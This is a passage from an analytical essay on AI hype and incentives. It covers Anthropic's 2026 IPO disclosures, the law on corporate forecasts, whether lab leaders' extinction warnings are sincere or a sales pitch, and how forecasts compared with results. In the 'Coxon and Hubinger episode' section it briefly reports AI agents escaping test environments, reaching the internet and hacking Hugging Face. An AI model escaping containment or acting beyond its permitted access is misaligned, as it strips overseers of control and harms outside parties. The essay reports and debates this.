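| Response to failure | Moravec recalled researchers promising more after falling short. *Exaggeration* | Many Americans later said they had never taken the project seriously. *Unclear* | Investors gave vendors a reason not to correct their mistake. *Motivated belief or exaggeration* |
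| Willingness to bet | McCarthy and Michie bet £250 each on computer chess. *Belief* | Feigenbaum paid for his own tour, though his companies might benefit. *Weak sign of belief* | The makers of Lisp machines staked their companies on them. *Belief, possibly motivated* |

The evidence of deliberate exaggeration is strongest for DARPA's managers, but only for what they said about dates and about Japan. Kahn's general optimism about AI seems to have been sincere. The early researchers probably believed their boldest forecasts, but the chess bet supports this for only one forecast, and Moravec's recollection suggests that some researchers exaggerated in later proposals.

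Motivated belief is the best explanation for the American alarm over Japan's Fifth Generation project, but it is little more than a guess. It depends heavily on one man's motives, and a candid letter from 1982 about Japan's prospects could overturn it if one were found.

The expert-systems boom looks like a sincere error that investors' money helped prolong. This conclusion is moderately strong for the companies that sold software tools and weaker for the market as a whole, where vendors' claims varied. Comparing vendors' internal sales forecasts with what they told investors would be a much better test.

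None of the four tests can detect selection, because a laboratory that a funder chose for its honest optimism would pass them all. Comparing rejected grant applications with funded ones would help. Selection would explain much of the winners' error if the losing laboratories' predicted dates were about right on average, but little if the losers were just as overoptimistic. Transport researchers can't easily make this comparison, because nobody learns what an unbuilt railway would have cost. Historians of AI can make it more easily, because they can check a rejected laboratory's forecast once anyone reaches the goal.

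## The case that the same incentives shape today's capability claims

Critics of today's AI companies disagree about whether hype requires anyone to lie. Bender and Hanna come closest to alleging deceit when they call the present boom a con. They argue that companies describe text-generating software as if it understood things because that raises valuations and helps sell the software as a substitute for workers.

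Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, describe something closer to a system that rewards bold claims. In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), they use the title phrase for AI that doesn't and can't work as its sellers advertise. One of their examples is a program from the hospital-software company Epic that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported that, given one patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't, the program gave the first a higher risk score 76% to 83% of the time. Guessing would score 50%. When University of Michigan researchers tested the program on their own hospital's patients in 2021, it scored 63%. Narayanan and Kapoor blame companies for much of the hype, but they also blame researchers who test programs carefully too rarely and journalists who rewrite press releases. These people could all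 believe what they say. Narayanan and Kapoor are more positive about the AI behind chatbots than about programs that predict people's futures.

In *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao argues that the company's leaders change the meaning of AGI to suit their audience, promising legislators cures for diseases and consumers a brilliant assistant. But Hao also met people in the industry whose faith in AGI struck her as sincere and almost religious. The AI Now Institute, a New York research organisation, is less concerned with what people believe. In *Artificial Power* (2025), it calls AGI "the argument to end all arguments", because someone who expects a machine to cure cancer soon will have little patience for complaints about its electricity use.

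The legal dispute between OpenAI and Elon Musk, one of its founders, has made some of the founders' private emails public. In 2015, when they were about to announce their funding, Musk wrote to Greg Brockman that they needed a much bigger figure than $100 million to "avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He proposed $1 billion and offered to cover whatever others didn't give. OpenAI later said the non-profit received roughly $135 million in donations. Yet in 2017 Brockman and his colleague Ilya Sutskever told Musk privately that they feared he could use AGI to become a dictator. This suggests that the founders, like Robert Kahn at DARPA, believed in the technology while choosing other claims for effect. These emails are around ten years old, though, and don't show what anyone at OpenAI thinks of its current models.

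The critics' case is better supported when it doesn't assume that anyone is lying, but that version also proves less. Investors who reward bold claims will reward the true ones too, so evidence that investors reward boldness doesn't show that the claims are wrong.

### What people gain from being believed

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has had to disclose its finances in detail because it sold shares to the public in November 2026. The initial public offering (IPO) raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Anthropic priced the shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78. That valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in May, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026).

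At those figures, each extra dollar on the share price adds about $18 billion to the company's value. On the first day of trading, the shares opened at $111.50 and fell to around $95 by mid-afternoon, cutting the company's value by nearly $300 billion. Investors are unlikely to have learned enough about Claude in those few hours to explain the drop. When a valuation depends so heavily on expectations, anyone who can change them has a lot to gain.

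Chief executives aren't the only people who gain. Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day. An ordinary researcher there who predicts rapid progress therefore also has a financial interest, even if the marketing department had no influence on the prediction.

Bold claims also help with recruitment. In a 2016 email that OpenAI later published, Sutskever wrote that the company didn't have to share its science forever, but that openness was the best strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". Anthropic's mission attracts people. The company told investors that morale could fall and staff could leave if they felt it wasn't living up to its values, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026).

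AI companies also market to customers. Anthropic spent more than $3 billion on marketing in the first half of 2026, a figure that "mildly shocked" Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom*. That was almost a fifth of its revenue for the period.

The spending commitments may create the strongest pressure. In its updated filing of 2 November, Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and an operating loss of $567 million. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had also committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Only $70 billion of the commitment falls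 due within 12 months, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

*Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that many of Anthropic's customers pay by usage and have made no long-term commitment, while the company owes minimum payments for computing whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic can therefore honour its contracts only if demand keeps growing or investors keep believing that it will. This puts it in much the same position as the founder who needs money by the spring. But the commitments are also a very large bet on the company's own forecast, which suggests that its leaders believe it. The bet is weaker evidence of belief than McCarthy's £250 because much of the money comes from other people, and either side can cancel at least one of the largest contracts,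 with Musk's SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion, at 90 days' notice.

Suppliers have simpler incentives. A chip maker such as Nvidia profits when AI companies expect to need more computing, and it gets paid long before anyone knows whether AGI will arrive. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic, but they also invest in it, rent it computers and resell its models, so their executives have several reasons to praise Claude. Their cloud marketplaces handled nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

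OpenAI hasn't sold shares to the public yet, but it plans to. It filed confidentially for an offering in June 2026, according to Wehner (2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Later that month it was reportedly considering a delay until 2027 because its chief executive, Sam Altman, was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). In August its finance chief told staff that it would list in 2027 or sooner, according to Dina (2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). What its leaders say about AGI before then could affect the share price.

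Lastly, companies want favourable policy. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI argued that if Chinese developers could train on any data and American companies lost the fair use defence, "the race for AI is effectively over". Feigenbaum had used Japan in much the same way. But companies don't always take the most profitable position. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the company has warned investors that the dispute could cost it customers.

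Anthropic has also tried to weaken its own financial incentives. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust of "financially disinterested trustees" generally has the power to elect a majority of its board. This might restrain some decisions, but the executives and staff who speak in public still have just as much to gain. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

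### How the incentives differ from those of the 1960s and 1980s

| | 1960s laboratories | 1980s vendors and DARPA | AI companies in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of stake | A few million dollars a year for a leading laboratory | Around $1 billion of private investment in 1985 | $81.3 billion raised in one offering |
| Speed of feedback | Decades for forecasts of human-level AI | Months or years | Days for a released model, unknown for AGI |
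| Paying customers | Almost none | Some, often needing consultants | Nearly 2,000 paying Anthropic at least $1 million a year |
| Legal liability | Almost none for a forecast | Securities law, for companies that sold shares | The same, with more money at risk |
| Rivals able to test a claim | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes for released models, no for unreleased ones |

The analogy holds best for claims about AGI. Like the forecasts of the 1960s, a forecast of AGI within a few years takes years to test and comes from someone who needs other people's money. Whether AGI has been achieved is harder to check than whether a computer has won a chess title. The temptation to exaggerate is also much greater. DARPA wanted $600 million for the first five years of Strategic Computing, which is about $2 billion in today's money, or roughly a fortieth of what Anthropic raised in one offering.

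The funders have changed as well. DARPA's director had to win over a few congressional committees, whose members could call in experts. According to Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its offering for retail investors. Most of these investors can't judge a forecast about machine intelligence.

The analogy mostly doesn't hold for claims about products. In the 1980s, a customer might need a year to discover that an expert system wouldn't work without a team of consultants. Today anyone with a subscription can try a new model on the day it comes out, and a company that pays by usage can move to a competitor the following week. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026, which suggests that customers compare providers.

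Revenue is still weaker evidence than it looks. Half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic $100,000 a year, but Fried reports that those payments made up less than 0.1% of these customers' total expenses in the third quarter. A large company can spend that much to experiment, or because its directors fear missing out. Corporations also rushed into AI in the 1980s, as Roger Schank complained at the time.

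Competition checks some claims much better than others. OpenAI would gain by showing that Claude programs less well than Anthropic says, and Anthropic would gain by showing the same about OpenAI's models. Neither would gain by persuading investors that AGI is further away than both companies have suggested. They also can't test each other's unreleased models or find out how much work AI does at the other company.

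If incentives distort what companies say today, exaggeration should be most common in forecasts and in statements about unreleased models or internal use, and rarest in statements about products that anyone can buy and test. Accurate product descriptions are weak evidence that a company's forecasts are accurate, and vice versa.

### What the law punishes

American securities law affects which claims companies exaggerate, because it treats some much more leniently than others. Courts ignore puffery, meaning praise so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it. If an executive calls a product revolutionary, investors usually can't sue when it turns out to be ordinary.

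The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives forecasts their own protection. Investors generally can't sue a listed company over a forecast if the company labelled it as one and gave meaningful warnings about what might go wrong. Even without the warnings, they have to prove the speaker knew the forecast was false.

This protection doesn't cover IPOs or companies that don't yet report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator. Anthropic's prospectus therefore lacked it, although courts have developed a similar rule for forecasts that come with specific warnings. Now that Anthropic has listed, its leaders can make forecasts more freely than they could in the prospectus.

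Liability for a false statement of fact also depends on where someone makes it. If an IPO prospectus contains an important falsehood, people who bought the shares can sue the company without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. If an executive says the same thing in an interview, anyone who sues has to prove intent or recklessness. Only people who bought or sold the company's securities can sue over the interview, so a member of the public who just believed it has no claim.

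In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a prospectus, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it proves wrong. It can still mislead if the speaker leaves out facts that undercut it. The law can therefore punish deliberate exaggeration, at least when someone finds emails that prove it, but a founder who sincerely believes a claim because it is in their interest to believe it will mostly escape liability.

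The SEC has acted against "AI washing", its term for false claims about using AI. In March 2024 it settled with Delphia, an investment adviser that said it fed its clients' personal data into AI to predict which companies would do well. The SEC found that Delphia didn't have the capability it described. Delphia paid $225,000 without admitting or denying the findings. In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had said its technology eliminated the need for human order-taking, but the SEC found that the vast majority of orders needed human help. The SEC imposed no fine, citing the company's cooperation and poor finances.

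Both companies got into trouble for claims about the present that someone could check. Neither case concerned a prediction of what AI would do in five years, and it's hard to see how the SEC could have brought a case over one. The penalties were also tiny compared with the sums AI companies now raise. So the law probably discourages large companies from claiming to have products that don't exist, but leaves them largely free to make optimistic predictions about what they will build next.

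### Interviews and filings

Anthropic's prospectus lets readers compare what the company's leaders say in public with what they will say when they can be held liable for it. The boldest language appears in both. In a video for prospective investors, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said, "I think if we do this right, we can create an age of miracles". The filing contains the same phrase in a sentence about the company's aims. The company can keep it because an aim isn't a promise, and no court could determine whether this one had been met.

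Amodei's public forecasts include numbers and dates, but the corresponding passages in Anthropic's S-1 filing are vaguer. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a risk factor in which the company says that its models write "a large and growing share of our code". Amodei has also put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, whereas the company warns in the filing that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks". Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down the danger in the filing and tries to sound as much as possible like a normal business.

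Filings are also biased. They lean towards pessimism because disclosing a danger makes a company harder to sue if the danger materialises, which gives lawyers a reason to add warnings. The risk factors in Anthropic's filing run to 69,800 words, about 30% of the document (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). Averaging this pessimism with the optimism of interviews wouldn't necessarily give the right answer.

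The more useful parts are specific facts that a company wouldn't normally advertise. Anthropic disclosed that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its rules, and that five customers supplied about a quarter of the total. It also told investors it expected its losses to continue.

Sceptics can be wrong about these facts too. In September the technology blogger Gruber (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy* that anyone who believed Anthropic was now profitable was "as crazy as they are", and that the company would plant such stories in the press but not put them in writing. Anthropic then reported an operating profit of $974 million for the second quarter in its filings, where it is legally liable for false statements. Gruber's doubts about its finances weren't baseless, because it made a loss again in the third quarter,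 but the leaked claim held up for the period it described.

One very bold idea about capabilities also passed legal review. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI, and notes that the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Amodei and his colleagues would have been unwise to tell shareholders that the business depended on self-improving AI if they regarded it as a story for journalists. They could still be motivated to believe in it, since the plan also justifies the spending.

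### When leaders talk down AI

Lab leaders sometimes say things that seem to harm their own interests. In August 2025 Altman told reporters that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI and that someone would lose "a phenomenal amount of money". That November Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told the BBC that the boom had "elements of irrationality" and that no company, including his own, would be immune if the bubble burst.

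Such remarks deserve more weight than the usual optimism, because the speakers had incentives not to make them. But making them may have done the speakers very little harm. Altman singled out startups that had raised money at absurd valuations with a handful of staff, and those startups were competing with OpenAI for capital and researchers. Google makes enough from advertising to survive a crash that would ruin some of its rivals. And Anthropic still raised a record sum a year after the warnings.

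These warnings were also about share prices. Investors can overpay for a technology that works extremely well, as many did with railways and the internet. Altman said in the same conversation that AI was the most important thing to happen in a very long time. Anyone who cites him as evidence that AI is overhyped should therefore specify whether they mean AI stocks or the technology itself.

Leaders have also played down AGI, and what they had at stake matters in those cases too. In February 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, dismissed companies' announcements that they had reached AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said he would look for much faster economic growth instead. Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI, but under their contract at the time, it could lose access to OpenAI's newest technology once OpenAI had achieved AGI. Nadella therefore had a good commercial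 reason to set the bar high, although his test is still sensible.

Altman said in August 2025 that AGI was "not a super useful term". Thirteen months later, Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. A critic would point out that OpenAI was by then preparing to sell shares, but its models had also improved enormously. The timing test that helped with the history of DARPA doesn't help here, because the incentive and the evidence grew over the same period.

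## Are warnings of catastrophe a sales pitch?

Some AI leaders who promise cures and growth also say that their technology could kill everyone. A warning about one's own product normally deserves more weight than a boast, because it goes against the speaker's interest. Critics reply that this warning is a boast, because a machine that could end humanity would have to be extraordinarily capable, and investors and customers will pay a lot for such a machine. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, jokes that an AI able to wipe out civilization "can surely handle some work emails on your behalf".

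In the 1980s, Feigenbaum warned about Japan. Today's AI leaders warn about what they are building themselves, so their warnings also promote their own companies to investors.

Critics often call such warnings criti-hype. Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, and defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". He meant outside critics who accept a company's inflated claims about its product but predict disaster instead of paradise. Others have since applied the word to the companies selling the technology. Vice described stories of technological ruin as "what people tell you when they're selling something".

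In either use, "hype" implies that the claim is inflated. If AI really could kill everyone, saying so wouldn't be hype, however much money it brought in. A warning can also benefit a company without that being the speaker's reason for giving it. A locksmith who warns his neighbours about burglars will probably sell more locks, but he may be warning them because he was burgled himself.

### The Coxon and Hubinger episode

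By early September 2026, OpenAI had disclosed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic and Meta then admitted that their models had also escaped during testing, as Leigh Phillips recounts in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026).

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent more than two years at OpenAI and four months at Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic. He wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as intended, publicly agreed. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%, and said Anthropic didn't yet have a plan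 for aligning superintelligent systems. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said more senior employees were generally more concerned, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

Richard Seymour gave the criti-hype reading in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), but he questioned Coxon and Hubinger's reasoning, not their sincerity. He argued that researchers say a model has "goals" as shorthand for regular patterns in its output, then treat those goals as real causes that could lead it to seek power. This argument is about the technology rather than anyone's motives, and it isn't very strong, because the agents that hacked Hugging Face did the same damage whether or not they had goals in Seymour's sense. Seymour had been harsher on X, where he called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" and said the industry had been making such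 claims for over a decade "as a PR game".

Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, thinks a warning can be both alarmist and a form of advertising. He writes that the warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not", which leaves open whether companies mean them to be. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, comes closer to alleging a motive. The article's full headline says the companies want people to believe AI could destroy the world so that they can enrich themselves, and Marx asks readers to treat the industry's warnings with caution.

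In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of AI companies, accepts that Coxon was in a position to report what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, and that at least some of them really do fear extinction. But he rejects the forecast. He argues that working on AI doesn't make someone an expert on war, and says he has never seen anyone from Coxon's camp explain convincingly how a superintelligent machine would get from wanting to kill people to killing all of them. Marcus is right to separate the two questions, because an insider is a strong witness to what colleagues believe and a reasonable one to what unreleased models can do, but has no special knowledge of how a society would defend itself.

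### Evidence about motive

Coxon said that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear privately. If their warnings were strategic exaggeration, they should sound calmer in private. Axios's reporters had been talking to dozens of people inside the companies for months and found them increasingly "spooked". Coxon is only one witness, and people may exaggerate their fear to reporters too. Still, these accounts describe the reverse of what happened at DARPA, where Clinton Kelly made researchers' private estimates more exciting.

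Hubinger's post would also make a poor advertisement. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* argues that Anthropic's warnings help it commercially because it pairs them with a claim to be the responsible developer, which sets it apart from competitors. Hubinger undercut that claim by telling the public that Anthropic had no plan. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei nevertheless responded that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Evidently, Amodei either didn't think the posts would seriously harm the company or thought that publicly contradicting his own safety researchers two months before selling shares would do more harm.

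Some people have given up money to warn of catastrophe. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still holds shares in OpenAI, so he could profit if warnings raise the value of every AI company, but quitting Anthropic would be a strange way to seek that profit. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. These sacrifices are good evidence that the people who made them are sincere, but much weaker evidence about the executives who kept their shares.

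Alexander's argument about the executives relies mainly on dates. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and before he worked in technology, Amodei took part in a long recorded debate about superintelligence destroying humanity. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalls that he was researching AI's risks by 2016. David Krueger, an AI researcher who entered the field before either company existed, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the story of a corporate publicity stunt was "demonstrably false", according to openparliament.ca. He conceded that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products.

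Alexander also repeats a story from The New Yorker about OpenAI in 2017. Amodei had hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who gave executives a presentation on how AI laboratories might cooperate to avoid a catastrophic arms race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman kept asking, "So how do we raise more money?" If Hedley remembers correctly, Brockman saw worrying about catastrophe and raising money as separate activities.

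But the fear helped raise money from the beginning. It was part of the reason for founding OpenAI in 2015, as Seymour points out, and Musk was warning that AI could make humanity extinct. Donors who are afraid of AI tend to fund researchers who share that fear, so the researchers' warnings can raise money even when they are sincere. The early dates show that later revenue didn't create Amodei's belief, but they can't show why his company repeats it so often now.

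Motivated belief is harder to rule out. Marks remarked that senior employees worry more, which could be because they know more about unreleased models. They also tend to own more shares and to have spent more of their careers on AI, so they have a stronger motive to believe that their work is momentous. But most people would much rather not believe that their work might kill their own children.

Self-interest seems more likely to affect what these researchers conclude from the danger than whether they believe in it. Seymour describes the usual justification for continuing, which is that worse people will build the technology if conscientious people don't. Someone who accepts this can fear AI and still keep their job, salary and shares. The justification may be true, but it deserves more suspicion than the belief that AI is dangerous because it is far more convenient.

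### Would anyone advertise this way?

In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport imagines Ford publishing a glossy report that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and adding that it can do nothing while "less cautious" carmakers exist. He wants AI companies to stop publishing similar warnings about their own products. But his example can also be used to defend the companies' sincerity, because if no ordinary company would advertise this way, perhaps the warnings aren't advertising.

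The comparison with trucks is imperfect because a truck that catches fire is defective, whereas an AI system that could outwit humanity would have the ability that customers pay for. Nuclear power is a closer parallel, since a reactor's danger and usefulness come from the same source of energy, yet electricity companies don't use the risk of meltdowns to attract customers.

AI companies' paid advertisements do not seem to rely on fear either. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. In his examples, people use AI to organise a book club or write a child's fan letter.

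If warnings were a reliable way to sell AI, more sellers would probably use them. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has probably gained as much from the boom as anyone. When a New Yorker writer raised the danger with him in 2023, he compared AI to a microwave oven. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By November 2023, with a popular product to sell, he was saying that he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and his 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* didn't mention extinction. By the autumn of 2026 he was calling for AI development to slow down. A simple sales motive doesn't explain these changes well, because OpenAI was raising billions of dollars during the years when he was reassuring people. A more complicated one could, if alarm attracts donors and idealistic researchers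 early on but puts off customers later.

### The charge that warnings shut out rivals

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He meant that Anthropic was frightening governments into adopting rules that would hurt startups. This differs slightly from the usual meaning of regulatory capture, which is that an industry has gained control of the agency that supervises it. Sacks was still making the accusation in August 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

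People with very different politics suspect that warnings of catastrophe are a sales pitch. Jones (2026) raises this suspicion in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for a campaign against the AI companies, despite regarding the risk of rogue AI building biological weapons as serious.

The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas. Amodei published a long statement rebutting what he called inaccurate claims. Fortune (2025) reported that the investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys" and disclosed that his firm had invested in it. Sacks was not a disinterested source either.

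Strict rules can favour a large company because much of the cost of obeying them is fixed. If every new model needed a $20 million outside safety test, Anthropic could easily afford the tests, but a startup that earns $40 million a year would spend half its annual income on each one.

Anthropic's proposal would spare most startups, however. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei calls for mandatory outside testing only of models above a threshold of computing power. The rule would mainly burden the leading companies and well-funded newcomers trying to catch up. He also wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release of models that pose unacceptable risks. Anthropic makes some of the most capable models, so it would be among the first companies subject to that power.

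A bill is better evidence of what a company wants than an essay is. In October 2026, someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices. It would have overridden some state laws and required the Commerce Department to get a court's permission before blocking a dangerous model. Mowshowitz (2026), who considers AI an extinction risk, wrote in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the bill was far too weak. He thought these provisions looked like Anthropic putting its business interests first. Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal lobbying, replied that the override should be narrow and that the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse. He agreed that parts of the draft could be improved.

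If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic asked for lighter rules than its own warnings would justify, which is nearly the opposite of what Sacks alleged. A weak national law could still benefit the company by replacing stricter state laws. Either way, the draft bill is better evidence of self-interest than the warnings are.

Four days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. If every company slowed down equally, Anthropic would stay ahead. But Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all welcomed Amodei's essay, even though an equal slowdown would keep their companies behind. They might accept that to keep out newcomers, or because they are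 frightened too. Either way, Karpf thinks the industry shouldn't regulate itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine.

### What warnings do to investment, sales and public support

A single warning reaches several audiences, and what attracts one may alarm another.

| Audience | How a warning could help the company | How it could hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Suggests a very powerful product | Suggests bans, delays and lawsuits |
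| Customers | Suggests ability | Suggests a product they can't control |
| Possible recruits | Attracts people who want to reduce the danger | Drives away people who don't want to add to it |
| Legislators | May lead to rules that rivals can't afford | May lead to a pause or a ban |
| Courts | Makes it harder for shareholders to say nobody told them | Helps injured people argue that the company knew |

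Critics who say that the benefits are larger mostly rely on timing. Anthropic raised $30 billion 17 days after Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on AI's dangers, in January 2026, and The New Republic considers this no coincidence. But it also says that Anthropic regularly issues warnings. If Anthropic issued one every 30 days, a deal on a random date would have a 17 in 30 chance of falling within 17 days of the latest warning. Investors had also probably started negotiating a deal of that size before the essay came out. Marcus claims that venture capitalists "toss in billions more" every time someone predicts the end of the world, but he gives no figures.

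Coxon's post drew more than 115 million views, and Anthropic still held its record offering two months later, so the warnings didn't scare investors away. It's much harder to tell whether they attracted any, because Anthropic's revenue was also growing very quickly. Nvidia's market value rose roughly eightfold in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, while Huang was dismissing the danger, so a company didn't need to issue warnings to excite investors. But some of Nvidia's customers were issuing them, which may have helped Nvidia indirectly.

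The political risks of these warnings are easier to see. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced research until the United States had strict safety rules. Sanders argued for it by saying that "the very people building this technology admit" the threat, Fortune (2026) reported. A company with Anthropic's spending commitments could hardly want such a law. Mowshowitz notes that the government had already blocked one model, Anthropic's Fable 5, without one. Yet in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including founders of Anthropic, signed a letter asking the government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development, according to another article in Fortune (2026).

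Warnings of catastrophe may also turn the public against AI, though this is less certain. Serazio calls AI a deeply unpopular technology, but people also dislike it because of jobs, electricity prices and copying, and it's unclear how much the talk of extinction adds. Repeated warnings may also stop working. Jones complains that when a new catastrophe is announced, he can't tell whether it is real or a company is about to sell shares. Leigh Phillips answers critics like him by pointing out that in the fable of the boy who cried wolf, the wolf eventually comes.

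Researchers could measure some of these effects by showing one group of investors or customers a description of an AI product with a warning and another group the same description without it, then comparing what each would pay. They could also check how AI companies' share prices move after unexpected warnings on days with little other news. Coxon's resignation would have made a good test, but Anthropic's shares weren't yet trading.

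## How interested parties' claims have compared with results

Many of the dates in lab leaders' forecasts have now passed, so the forecasts can be checked without knowing what the leaders privately believe. If incentives inflate the forecasts, leaders should usually have expected too much too soon, and people with less at stake should have been more accurate. Since early 2025, lab leaders have been too optimistic, though often by months rather than decades. But people with less at stake have mostly done worse, because they expected far too little progress.

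### Eighteen months of forecasts

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of AI progress with what company leaders, AI experts, superforecasters and the general public had expected. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. They and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, though only slightly by Todd's reckoning. His rule of thumb is that if a leader said something would happen in six months, it tended to happen in six to 18.

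Todd also scored himself, partly on forecasts he had made for a panel of experts from August 2025. The measures included FrontierMath, a set of original, extremely hard mathematics problems; LiveCodeBench Pro, which tests competitive programming; and the time horizon, measured by the testing organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes 80% of the time, based on how long a skilled person would need.

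| Measure, for the end of 2026 | What others expected | His own forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Mostly less than he did | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Less than he did, on average | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | About 3 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue | $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $225 billion for frontier companies | $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026 |

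Todd had expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% only in 2030. Part of the error in his forecast may come from the test itself, because Epoch AI, which runs it, corrected errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Scores from before and after the correction aren't strictly comparable. But the best model had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, more than he had expected for the end of 2026.

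Revenue figures are harder to explain away than test results because companies can't raise them by choosing favorable test settings. Even *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that described an unusually fast path to superhuman AI, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd thinks revenue is the one measure on which he may have been too optimistic.

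Todd has an interest in finding that almost everyone underestimated AI. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that AGI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing AI chief executives' hype. He also writes a newsletter about AGI. But he included his own wrong predictions, and most of the figures can be checked against public records.

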